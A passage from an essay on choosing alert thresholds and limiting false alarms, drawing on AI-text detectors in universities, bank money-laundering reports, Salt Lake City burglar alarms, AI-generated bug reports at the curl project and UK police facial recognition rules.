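In the scanning example, the score at the 0.5% cap is about 23 times as common among dangerous people as among harmless ones. With a base rate of 1%, the cap therefore treats a false alert as about a quarter as bad as a miss (a ratio of 23/99). If a miss counts as a loss of 99, a false alert must count as a loss of about 23. The operator bears 1 of that, which leaves about 22 for the person flagged, instead of the 9 in the original example. Anyone who thinks 22 is too high has a reason to loosen the cap.

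The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. The same cap would treat 43 false alerts as equal to one miss if one person in 1,000 were dangerous, but would treat a single false alert as nearly six times as bad as a miss if one in five were. Defenders can reply that they never meant to set a ratio, and that a promise to harmless people is worth keeping even when the ratio changes. That is persuasive for moderate changes. But few people would keep the cap at 0.5% if a fifth of the people entering a building were carrying bombs, and anyone who would relax it then accepts that false alerts can be traded against misses at some point.

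A more practical flaw of the Neyman–Pearson rule is that it uses up the whole allowance of false alerts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, raising Pangram's false-alert rate from 0.05% to 0.5% cut its misses of Claude Opus 4 text from 1.8% to 0.35%. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, that would catch one or two more AI essays and flag about four more honest ones. A university that considers a false accusation at least as bad as a miss should therefore keep its false-alert rate well below the cap. The solution is to calculate both the social threshold and the threshold that meets the cap, then use the stricter one. The cap then limits the harm to third parties, and the operator may cause that much only when the social threshold also allows it.

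### What should be capped?

A false-alert rate is a share of cases, but the same person may be a case many times. Bambauer (2015), in *Hassle*, makes a related point about American police, who need a certain level of suspicion before they may search someone. She argues that courts should look at both the hit rate and the hassle rate. Her hit rate is the share of searches that find evidence, which is a form of precision, not the share of harmful cases that set off an alert. The hassle rate is the chance that an innocent person is stopped or searched.

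To show why precision isn't enough, she imagines a sound study finding that 60% of student rooms at Harvard contain illegal drugs. A search of any one room would probably find drugs. But if police searched the rooms of all 6,000 students, they would search 2,400 innocent people, and the hassle rate would be 100%.

The hassle rate also depends on how common the crime is, even when precision stays the same. Suppose Boston's police had a method that found every offender and was right about one suspect in three. If they used it for the city's 403 murders in 2011, they would search 806 innocent people, or 0.13% of the population. If they used it for about 90,000 thefts, they would search 180,000 innocent people, or 28% of the population.

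Hassle grew quickly in New York. In 1997 and 1998, a police unit there stopped 45,000 people and made 9,500 arrests. If it stopped nobody twice, the average resident had about a 0.5% chance of a fruitless stop over the two years. In 2010 and 2011, the city's police made nearly 1.3 million stops, or about one for every six residents. Only 6% of stops in that programme led to an arrest. A federal judge later ruled the programme unconstitutional, and Bambauer notes that both the number of stops and the weak grounds for them troubled the judge.

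A cap on the number of errors wouldn't work as well as a cap on the hassle rate, which accounts for population size. In 2011 an American surveillance court objected that the National Security Agency was mistakenly collecting up to 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. Bambauer points out that in a population of 300 million, this is about a 0.02% chance per person. The same number of errors would be intolerable in a small town.

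For students, even a strict cap on each essay allows a lot of hassle over a whole degree. Suppose the false-alert rate is 0.5%, an honest student submits 40 essays, and the detector's errors are independent of each other. Then:

chance of at least one false accusation = 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep that chance below 1%, the university would need a false-alert rate of about 0.025% per essay, or one in 4,000. These figures assume that every alert leads to an accusation. If a lecturer dismisses an alert without troubling the student, that alert doesn't count toward the hassle rate.

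### Repeated errors

A detector's errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles an AI's in one essay is likely to write the same way in the next. The table compares three possibilities for 10,000 honest students who each submit 40 essays. The average false-alert rate is 0.5% in every row, which gives a total of about 2,000 false accusations.

| Who is at risk | Students accused at least once | Students accused three or more times | Accusations per accused student |
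|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at 0.5% per essay | 1,817 | 11 | 1.1 |
| One student in 10, at 5% per essay | 871 | 323 | 2.3 |
| One student in 50, at 25% per essay | 200 | 200 | 10 |

In the last row, 200 honest students would face about ten accusations each, and few would probably finish their degrees. Yet that row would look best if a university measured hassle by how many students ever faced an accusation. Bambauer suggests counting repeated stops more heavily, because studies have found that each further stop adds more frustration and distrust than the one before.

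Repeated errors can also mislead whoever judges the case. Two false alerts about the same student can seem to have only a one in 40,000 chance of happening, which a misconduct panel could easily take as proof of cheating. For a student with a 25% false-alert rate, the chance is one in 16. The panel shouldn't treat the second alert as independent evidence unless it knows how often the detector flags that student's honest work.

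Hansson's requirement of fairness therefore supports capping each person's risk over a whole period, not just the average risk per essay. But a university rarely has enough of a student's honest writing to measure her false-alert rate, and can more easily measure the rate for a group.

### Separate limits for groups

Garland recommends collecting essays that students are known to have written themselves, grouping them by first language, degree course, year and type of assignment, and measuring the false-alert rate in each group before using a detector. The university would then set a separate threshold for each group, and wouldn't use the detector for groups where it performs too badly. Without such checks, a low average can hide a high rate for a minority, as it did for Black women in the British test of police face searches.

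Applying the same cap to every group usually means using different thresholds, which makes miss rates unequal. Suppose most students' honest essays follow the bell curve from the scanning example, and AI essays follow the curve for dangerous people. A threshold that flags 0.5% of honest essays then catches 28% of AI essays. If second-language students' honest writing is half a standard deviation closer to the AI's, the same threshold flags 1.9% of their honest essays. Raising their threshold brings this down to 0.5%, but the detector then catches only 14% of the AI essays they submit, half the rate for other students.

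Other students could reasonably object to that. The university would also have to decide who counts as a second-language writer, and students would have an incentive to claim to be one. It could avoid these problems by using the higher threshold for everyone, but would then catch only 14% of AI essays from any group. Separate thresholds for different types of assignment are easier to defend, because everyone who does the same assignment faces the same standard. But they don't help much if the unequal risk comes from students' own writing styles.

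A group limit is still an average, so one student in the group can face a much higher risk than the rest. Equality between groups can also be a bad target. *What is a fair distribution of risk?* (2012) observes that our aims of reducing risks and sharing them fairly can conflict. A university could equalise false-alert rates by falsely accusing more native speakers, which would help nobody. A separate cap for each group avoids this problem because no group's rate has to rise to meet it.

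Protecting the worse-off group may require less sacrifice in the long run than it first seems to. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a lender's decisions affect its applicants' later credit scores, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. Accepting more applicants from a disadvantaged group costs the lender money at first, but it can eventually leave the lender better off and the group with fewer rejections. This depends mainly on the applicants on whom the lender expects only to break even. If a loan makes them less costly to the lender in future than a rejection would, giving more weight to fairness can benefit both the lender and the group. If the lender also accepts fewer people from the advantaged group to make the groups equal, it comes out ahead only if its gains on one group outweigh its losses on the other.

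The model also shows that a gain for the lender doesn't prove that applicants are better off. If the lender judges its decisions by their accuracy, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy.

This only weakly supports separate alert thresholds, because a loan can improve someone's finances, but a higher threshold only spares an honest student an accusation. A university might see a similar delayed benefit from a higher threshold if false accusations drive good students away or damage their later work. But the higher threshold might also encourage some students in the protected group to cheat, and we can't tell from the lending model which effect would be larger.

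## Making operators pay for false alerts or check them first

Someone has to choose the number for a cap and enforce it. The usual alternative in economics is for a regulator to charge the operator for the harm each false alert does to other people, and let the operator choose its own threshold.

### How a charge changes the threshold

With a charge of t for each false alert, the threshold that minimises the operator's own costs becomes:

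threshold with a charge = (C_FA + t) / (C_FA + t + C_M)

If the charge t equals the external cost of a false alert, the operator's best threshold is the social threshold. In the earlier example of scanning 100,000 people, that charge is 9. An operator that kept its private threshold would pay about 141,000 in charges. Moving to the social threshold would cut the charges to 14,000 and save the operator about 102,000 overall, even though its other costs would rise.

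A charge also affects whether an operator runs the system at all. With no detector, the 1,000 dangerous people would do 99,000 of harm. With the detector at its private threshold, the total cost to everyone is 173,000, which is worse than having no detector. An operator that pays only its own costs would still run it, but one that also pays the charge would not run it at that threshold.

Fining only misses lowers the threshold. Suppose the state ignores false alerts and fines the operator 99 for each miss, doubling what a miss costs it. The private threshold falls to about 0.005. The system catches 70 more dangerous people but flags about 9,700 more harmless ones, and the total cost rises to about 263,000, excluding the fines. A fine for misses makes more sense if misses also harm third parties and the operator neglects that harm, as a chatbot company might. But if the operator already gives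 too little weight to false alerts, fining only misses lowers a threshold that is already too low.

### Banks and suspicious transactions

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studied American banks, which the government could fine for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. One false report was about Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

Takáts's 2006 draft sets out a model with two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction:

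1. The transaction is either legal or laundering, and neither player knows which.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it sees a signal that is either suspicious or ordinary, and sometimes wrong.
3. A bank that has monitored decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

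The bank can't say in a short report exactly how suspicious it was of a transaction, and the government can't work out later what the bank knew. A report is therefore useful only because the bank doesn't report other transactions.

In an invented example that fits the model, 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious signals, half of the reported transactions are laundering, compared with about 1% of the rest. The government concentrates on the reports and prosecutes 74% of all laundering. If the bank reports everything, the government can't tell which transactions are suspicious, so it spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes 16%. It would prosecute the same share with no reports, and the bank would save the cost of monitoring and paperwork.

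The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring a transaction costs $50, a report costs $100, and the government has a 2% chance of discovering the truth about an unreported transaction. If a bank sees an ordinary signal and doesn't report the transaction, it has about a one in 4,100 chance of being fined. It will therefore file a pointless report if the fine is above $410,000. If the fine is below about $38,000, the bank won't monitor transactions. Any fine between those limits gives the best result.

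Suppose software cuts the cost of a report to $5. The bank reports everything once the fine exceeds $20,500, but it still won't monitor unless the fine is at least $28,000, so no fine can make it both monitor and report selectively. Takáts's remedy is a fee for each report. With a $20 fee, any fine between about $30,000 and $102,500 would work. The government could return the revenue to the banking industry, because the fee is meant to make banks think before filing.

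Takáts's fee applies to true reports as well as false ones, so nobody has to find out which are which. In the scanning example, a fee of about 8.2 on every alert would produce the same threshold as a charge of 9 on each false one. The fee is meant to cover the harm each report does by making other reports less informative. Takáts's model leaves out harm to innocent customers, which would justify a higher fee.

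The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to get caught, and the same fine deters it more.

### Does pressure on banks produce worse reports?

American figures are consistent with the model. Total fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But Takáts counted only cases where laundering was the most serious offence, so his figures omit cases where a bank's report helped convict someone of a more serious crime.

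Evidence from Italy seems to point the other way. In *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) studied banks' reports before and after inspections, using data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-laundering authority. In their 2019 working paper, they found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

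That is good evidence that inspections don't produce only padding. Precision, the share of reports that are good, could still have fallen. If a bank's good reports rose from 50 to 60 and its poor ones from 50 to 90, precision would drop from 50% to 40%.

Italy's fines may also never have become excessive, which is the point at which more pressure stops improving reporting in Takáts's model. According to FStech's *Italy urged to strengthen money laundering enforcement by global watchdog*, an international review described Italy's penalties for breaches of reporting duties as limited and not sufficiently dissuasive. If penalties were also weak when Gara and colleagues collected their data, we would expect inspections to improve reporting.

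dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues returned to the question in Italy in 2022. They treat excessive reporting as a crucial weakness that any anti-laundering system has to fix. In Italy, as in the United States, a financial intelligence unit receives the banks' reports before the courts become involved. Takáts's model combines these bodies into a single government, so it leaves out any sorting that the unit does. Good sorting could reduce the damage from poor reports, though it would use up the unit's time.

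Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that fear of penalties for not reporting led banks and others in most countries to file more reports with lower-quality information. They found that this didn't happen in the Netherlands, which may be an exception. Fines for failing to report therefore don't inevitably give a government too many useless reports.

### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

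Attempts to charge people for false alerts have a much longer history with burglar alarms. When a sensor goes off, a monitoring company usually phones the property and calls the police if nobody gives the right code. The owner gets the protection, but the public pays for the police response, and other callers wait longer.

*Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94% to 99% of the burglar alarms American police respond to are false. Each response usually takes two officers 20 minutes. In the early 2000s, false alarms took up the equivalent of 35,000 full-time officers.

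Many cities have tried fines. Salt Lake City used to give each alarm owner four free responses to false alarms, then charged $100 for each further one, which was more than the $60 the police estimated a response cost them. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*, permits, warnings, fines and suspensions together had "only a modest effect". Because the first four responses were free, this is weak evidence against charging from the start. But Blackstone and colleagues found that fines had limited lasting success elsewhere too.

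Salt Lake City police were taking up to 40 minutes to reach an alarm by 2000, and officers were becoming complacent, according to the police department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001). On 1 December that year, the city began requiring someone to confirm signs of a break-in before the police would come. A private guard usually did this, charging about $35 per visit and typically arriving within 15 minutes. The police gave confirmed break-ins top priority. They still answered panic, robbery and duress alarms without verification, because a person normally sets these off by hand.

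Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001, and to 350 by 2016. Most of the initial fall followed directly from the policy. The Salt Lake City Police Department says that panic and hold-up alarms generally make up only 10% of alarm responses, so refusing to attend the other 90% would produce a fall of about this size even if there were just as many false alarms. Whether the policy succeeded depends on what happened to other callers and to burglary.

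Other callers did get faster help. The average time from dispatch to arrival at the most urgent calls fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 11 minutes 12 seconds in 2001, although the number of patrol officers fell from 239 to 198. It then halved to 5 minutes 32 seconds in 2002. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the police needed a year to adapt their planning. But alarm responses hardly changed between 2001 and 2002, and road improvements may have eased traffic. The evidence that verification sped up responses is therefore stronger for the small improvement in 2001 than for the larger one in 2002.

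The effect on burglary is harder to judge. The city recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000, 2,209 in 2001 and 2,512 in 2002. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports that the 2001 figure wrongly included some shoplifting and other thefts, and that burglaries fell by 1.9% when those are excluded.

Blackstone and colleagues instead estimated how many burglaries Salt Lake City would have had without verification. They combined figures from cities that hadn't adopted it, weighted so that together they resembled Salt Lake City's population, police numbers, income, unemployment, alarms and burglaries before the change. Salt Lake City had 26% fewer burglaries than this mixture. The researchers write, "we do not claim causation", and they had only three years of data from before the change and few cities with long records. Their results make it unlikely that verification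 caused a wave of burglaries, as critics had feared, but it is much less certain that it reduced burglaries by 26%.

### Where did the valid alarms go?

Police attended 64 valid alarms in 2000 and five in 2001. At first sight, the policy seems to have made them miss 59 real emergencies a year.

A better explanation is that the police counted confirmed burglaries separately from valid alarms. Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City* reports that guards called the police to 15 burglaries in the first three months. Twelve of these calls came in January and February 2001, more than twice the number of valid alarms that the police recorded for the whole year. At that rate, guards would have reported about 60 burglaries a year, close to the 64 valid alarms in 2000.

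In those three months, guards also called the police to 16 doors left open by mistake. About half of their calls were therefore about real burglaries, compared with fewer than one in 100 alarm responses before. Of the other alarms police responded to, 99% were still false, because most were panic alarms that nobody had verified.

These figures cover only three months, and they don't include burglaries that guards missed or burglaries at properties whose owners hadn't arranged for anyone to check. Matching alarm companies' records with later burglary reports would help find these cases.

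Verification has worked less well in some other cities. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says it typically reduces alarm calls by about 90%, but in the eight cities that Blackstone and colleagues list, the reductions ranged from 7% to 97%, and only three were close to 90%. Broomfield, Colorado, where calls fell by 7%, rarely fined owners and let officers answer alarms when they weren't busy. Salt Lake City introduced new fines along with verification, starting at $50 for the first false response and rising to $400 for the fifth, so its results reflect both measures.

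The policy also made alarms less attractive. New alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% between the five years before the policy and the five years after. We would expect some loss of sales when owners start paying costs they used to pass on to others, but the drop could still harm the public if alarms deter burglars from whole neighbourhoods. The alarm industry opposed verification, and a poll it commissioned found the law broadly unpopular with the city's voters, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*. After similar objections, Los Angeles compromised by allowing each owner two false alarms a year before requiring verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*.

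### AI-written bug reports

The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for true alerts. A small team maintains curl, which is used in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations.

From 2019 the project offered rewards for reports of security flaws. Researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. At that average, someone who spent $115 worth of time on a report needed a one in ten chance of being right to break even, while someone who got a chatbot to write one for a dollar needed only about a one in 1,150 chance. The maintainers had to check every report, including the wrong ones.

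In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough.

The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne, a reporting platform, to GitHub. The number of reports dropped, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether ending the payments or changing platforms was the cause. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% were now real vulnerabilities, and many others identified ordinary bugs.

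Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models also improved at about the same time, and by then almost every report involved AI. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, which one project's decision to stop paying can't explain. Payments alone can't explain the earlier flood either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no meaningful increase. Separating the two causes would require comparing projects that stopped paying in early 2026 with similar ones that continued.

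Better precision didn't reduce the maintainers' work. If 100 reports in 2025 contained five vulnerabilities, 200 reports at the new rate would contain about 30, and the rest would have risen from 95 to 170. The true reports also needed fixes and public advisories, so Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on them.

In July 2026 the curl project accepted vulnerability reports only from paying customers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt immediate relief and that no emergency arose. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause. He took this to mean that companies using curl weren't worried, though each may also have hoped that another would pay. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the delay.

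The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that since 26 October the project has asked people to file less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that volunteers can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but the maintainers judged that they had no better option because they were struggling to cope.

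Much of the problem now comes from reports that are correct but unimportant. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Each finding came with a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw appear. A reproducer verifies that something goes wrong, but not that an attacker could use it to hurt anyone.

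The same scanner had helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which the project fixed in October. By late November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. A charge that discouraged trivial reports might also have discouraged reports of some of those vulnerabilities.

### Who has to know what

A charge, a lawsuit and a check can all make false alerts less harmful, but they require different people to find out different things.

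| Remedy | Who must find something out | What they must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per false alert | Regulator | Which alerts were false, and how much harm they do on average |
| Fee per alert | Regulator | How many alerts there were, and how much harm they do on average |
| Liability for negligence | Victim and court | Who caused the harm, how large it was, and what a careful operator would have done |
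| Strict liability | Victim and court | Who caused the harm, and how large it was |
| Compensation scheme | Scheme's administrator | Who suffered harm, and how large it was |
| Verification | Person checking the alert | Whether this alert is true |

Under negligence law, an operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court therefore has to decide what threshold and checks would have been reasonable, as one may in the Kenwood students' claim against Omnilert. If courts treat the social threshold as reasonable, an operator that adopts it owes no damages, even to the 1,557 harmless people it still flags in the scanning example.

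Strict liability makes the operator pay for the harm even if it was careful. The court doesn't have to work out the right threshold, because an operator that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to find it. If every victim recovered the full loss of 9, strict liability would lead to the same threshold as the ideal charge, and the money would go to the victims.

Few victims are likely to sue over a small harm. If only one in ten recovered the loss, strict liability would work like a charge of 0.9. The operator would choose a threshold of about 0.019, and the total cost would be about 117,000, compared with 173,000 with no liability and 71,000 at the social threshold. Under negligence law, the operator might still not take reasonable care, because adopting the social threshold would cost it 57,000, while ignoring the standard and paying occasional damages would cost about 42,000.

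If only one in ten victims sues, courts could multiply damages by ten. That would correct the operator's incentives, but the victim who sued would get ten times their loss and the other nine would get nothing.

A compensation scheme could pay victims of false alerts without a lawsuit. If the operator funded it in proportion to its false alerts, the scheme would also correct the operator's threshold. Taxpayer funding would leave the threshold unchanged, while a charge that goes to the treasury can correct it but doesn't help the people whom the police searched. The payments shouldn't exceed the harm, or some people might try to set off the system on purpose.

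### When checking is better than charging

Checking an alert first could prevent a wrongful search, and we can see this without putting a price on the search. In Salt Lake City, the case for checking burglar alarms first was strong even without counting the harm to other callers. Sending the police to 100 alarms cost about $6,000, while sending guards to all 100 and the police to the one real burglary among them would cost about $3,560.

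Checks can also help a system catch more dangerous people. Suppose a check in the scanning example costs 1 per alert, prevents nine out of ten wrongful searches and never dismisses a true alert. The best threshold is then about 0.029. At that threshold, the system catches 678 dangerous people instead of 440, about 615 harmless people are searched instead of 1,557, and the total cost is about 50,000. A charge without a check can't reduce the total below 71,000. If the checker wrongly dismissed one true alert in 20, the total would rise by only about 3,400.

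The operator wouldn't necessarily pay for such checks voluntarily, because in this example they cost it money and benefit the people it would otherwise have searched. A charge could give it a reason to check, but only if the regulator charges for wrongful searches rather than for every false alert. If the operator also had to pay for false alerts that a reviewer had already dismissed, it would gain nothing by catching its own mistakes. It would also pay the same for an alert that took a reviewer ten seconds to dismiss as for one that sent armed officers to a school.

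Verification delays the response. A guard who took 15 minutes to reach a building was an improvement on police who took 40, but waiting for a guard would be dangerous during a shooting. The result of the check also has to determine the response, which it failed to do at Kenwood.

### Where these remedies fall short

Some harms are too diffuse for lawsuits. An emergency caller who waited longer because of false alerts could hardly prove which phone had caused the delay. A regulator could instead charge operators for the average delay that false alerts cause, without identifying any victim. Ideally, the charge would rise when dispatchers were busy.

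Fines also work differently on public bodies. If a court fines a school district for wrongful searches, the money comes from taxpayers or from the budget for educating the students whom the system flagged, and the officials who chose the threshold may lose nothing. A city could instead charge a police unit for its system's false alerts and let the unit keep whatever it saves by reducing them. This would work only if the city didn't top up the unit's budget whenever the charges used it up.

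Charging for false alerts can also deter true ones. Raising the threshold always loses some true alerts, and this is worthwhile if the operator bears the full cost of misses. But if most of that cost also falls on strangers, charging only for false alerts will push the threshold too high. Suppose that in the scanning example a miss cost the operator 1 and strangers 98. A charge of 9 per false alert would make the operator wait until it was 91% sure, although the social threshold would still be 9.2%. The regulator would also have to charge for misses, which would require someone to find them.

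Online companies that report child sexual abuse are in a similar position, since a missed report can leave children in danger who have no connection with the company. If the government charged for poor reports, a company could avoid the charge by looking less carefully, because it has to report only the material it knows about. A separate duty to look would prevent this, but inspectors would have to judge how hard each company was trying.

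Rewards for true alerts encourage people to look for problems, but they can also encourage guessing, as they did at curl. Requiring a deposit that reporters lose if they are wrong could discourage this. With a $1,150 reward and a $100 deposit, someone who spends a dollar on a report would need about an 8% chance of being right to break even. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, considered charging reporters an entry fee but decided against it for now. International payments and refund disputes would create more work for the maintainers, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A deposit would have the same problems, and the maintainers would also have to decide who should get the money back.

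## Who should have the authority to set the threshold

Charges and checks make operators more careful, but someone still has to choose the threshold and any cap. That could be the vendor (through the default setting it sells), the operator, a regulator, or the people exposed to the errors.

| Who chooses | What they know | Which errors they feel | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How its scores behave in tests | Either kind, if it costs them customers | Customers, and courts in negligence claims |
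| Operator | Its own staff, local threats and the people it is looking for | Blame for misses, and staff time lost to false alerts | Courts, elected officials and the press |
| Regulator | Results from many operators | Neither directly, though it may be blamed for both | Parliament and courts |
| People exposed | What a wrongful stop is like, and how much they fear crime | Both, but unequally | Nobody, unless they choose representatives |

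The vendor has the weakest claim to set the threshold, because it doesn't know what its customers do after an alert. Apple chose one crash-detection threshold for its phones, and the dispatchers in Colorado could complain about it but not change it. A vendor can still give customers the hit rate and false-alert rate at every setting, which they need to choose well.

### How British police choose

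British police forces set their own thresholds for live facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. London's Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, up from an earlier minimum of 0.6.

No law obliges a force to follow the recommendation. South Wales Police can set its threshold below 0.64 "with a full rationale". Essex and Suffolk use different software at 0.55, and Suffolk says it might go lower to find suspects after a terrorist attack, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Police guidance calls for an "acceptable" false-alert rate but doesn't give a number.

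Before the government began consulting on a new law in December 2025, a Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the department kept no record of each police force's settings because the forces published them on their websites. But the information can be hard to find there. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the size of the watch list and the number of alerts and faces seen at each deployment, but has no column for the threshold.

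Between January and 16 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces at a threshold of 0.64 and raised about 2,900 alerts, 17 of them false. That is one false alert for every 270,000 faces, or one for every 170 alerts. The Met also counts about 50 alerts as true although it never confirmed them. If all of those were false, the rate would be about one in 70,000 faces. In a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the police recorded one false alert among 470,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

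### Why a rule should fix an error rate and not a score

Face-recognition scores, like those from AI-text detectors, can't be compared between systems. Each vendor's software turns a face into a set of numbers and measures how close two sets are on its own scale. If a vendor replaced every score with its square root, 0.64 would become 0.8, and a customer who moved the threshold from 0.64 to 0.8 would get the same alerts as before. Essex's threshold of 0.55 therefore isn't necessarily more lenient than London's 0.64. At 0.70, the software that searches custody photographs had a false-alert rate of about a third.

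Even on one system, the error rate rises with the size of the watch list, as it does with the size of a custody database. The laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. The false-alert rate was 0.002% with a watch list of 1,000 people and 0.017% with 10,000, according to High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

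The Met's watch lists now hold about 18,000 people. If the false alert rate kept rising in proportion to the size of the list, a threshold of 0.6 would have produced about 1,400 false alerts among the 4.65 million faces, instead of 17. The 0.04 change in threshold may account for much of the difference, though newer software or differences between the test and the street could explain part of it.

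A rule that fixed the match score would let errors increase whenever a police force enlarged its watch list or changed its software. A better rule would cap the false-alert rate for the largest watch list the force intends to use, for example at one in 100,000 faces.

To be 95% confident that the false alert rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs to scan about 300,000 faces of people who aren't on the list without a single false alert. Recruiting that many volunteers is impractical, but London's cameras scan 300,000 faces in less than three weeks.

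### The case for leaving the choice to the police

A police force knows who it is looking for, how many officers are available to check alerts, and whether an attack has just happened. Suffolk's example fits the cost-minimising rule, under which the force should accept 50 times as many false alerts for each extra hit if a miss becomes 50 times as bad after an attack. A regulator that took a month to approve the change would be too slow to help.

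The police are also accountable for missed matches. If the cameras failed to spot a wanted rapist who then attacked someone, most people would blame the police, not the regulator. A regulator that heard mainly from people whom officers had wrongly stopped might set thresholds too high.

London's results help the case for letting police set the threshold, because no law required the Met to adopt its threshold of 0.64. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests and urges ministers to enable the technology rather than over-regulate it.

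The Met's threshold could be too strict. Suppose Londoners would accept ten brief mistaken stops to find one more wanted person. If returning to 0.6 did add 1,400 false alerts, it would be worthwhile as long as it also added at least 140 true ones, an increase of about 5%. The Met's record doesn't show whether it would, because it doesn't include the wanted people the system missed.

But London's cameras operate in public, and campaigners attend deployments to watch them. Police search the national database of custody photographs out of public view. Police chiefs ordered a stricter threshold for those searches, then abandoned it a month later because forces had complained about losing leads. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, says the police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" when they claim high accuracy, according to Biometric Update.

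Local knowledge is a good reason to let a police force choose any threshold that keeps it under a national cap, and to let it exceed the cap briefly in an emergency. It doesn't justify letting the force choose the cap itself, because how much risk an innocent passer-by should have to bear is a moral question, and the police have no special knowledge of the answer.

### What the courts have decided

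In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Holgate and Farbey explain that the force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. The court didn't fault the force's thresholds, and a lower court had said it was neither necessary nor practical for the legal framework to define the "sensitivity settings". The appeal judges also found that the force hadn't done enough to check its software for racial or sexual bias, so a force must investigate who bears the errors.

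The Court of Appeal considered the effect on someone whom the cameras scan without triggering an alert to be negligible. It added that this effect didn't become weightier because many other people experienced it too, since weighing it required judgment, not multiplication. The cost-minimising rule relies on that kind of multiplication, so a court that reasoned this way about false alerts would reject part of the calculation. But the judges were discussing people whom the police hadn't stopped, and a wrongful stop is a much greater harm.

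In April 2026 the judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed a challenge to the Met's newer policy by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had held after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The claimants argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion. They didn't argue that the harm to the public outweighed the benefit, and the judges stressed that they weren't assessing the merits of the technology. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One of them is whether a threshold of 0.64 is fair to passers-by.

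### What a regulator could add

The government's consultation on a new law closed on 12 February 2026, and ministers responded on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute and a single oversight body to take over the work of several existing ones. The new body could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Systems will need independent testing for bias, and a legal code of practice will set standards for every force.

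The announcement doesn't include a maximum false-alert rate. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. The bill had not yet reached Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November.

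*Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends putting general rules and safeguards in an act of Parliament and detailed rules in secondary legislation, which is easier to change. Parliament could then require a cap on false alerts without specifying the number in the bill, and let the regulator lower the cap as software improves.

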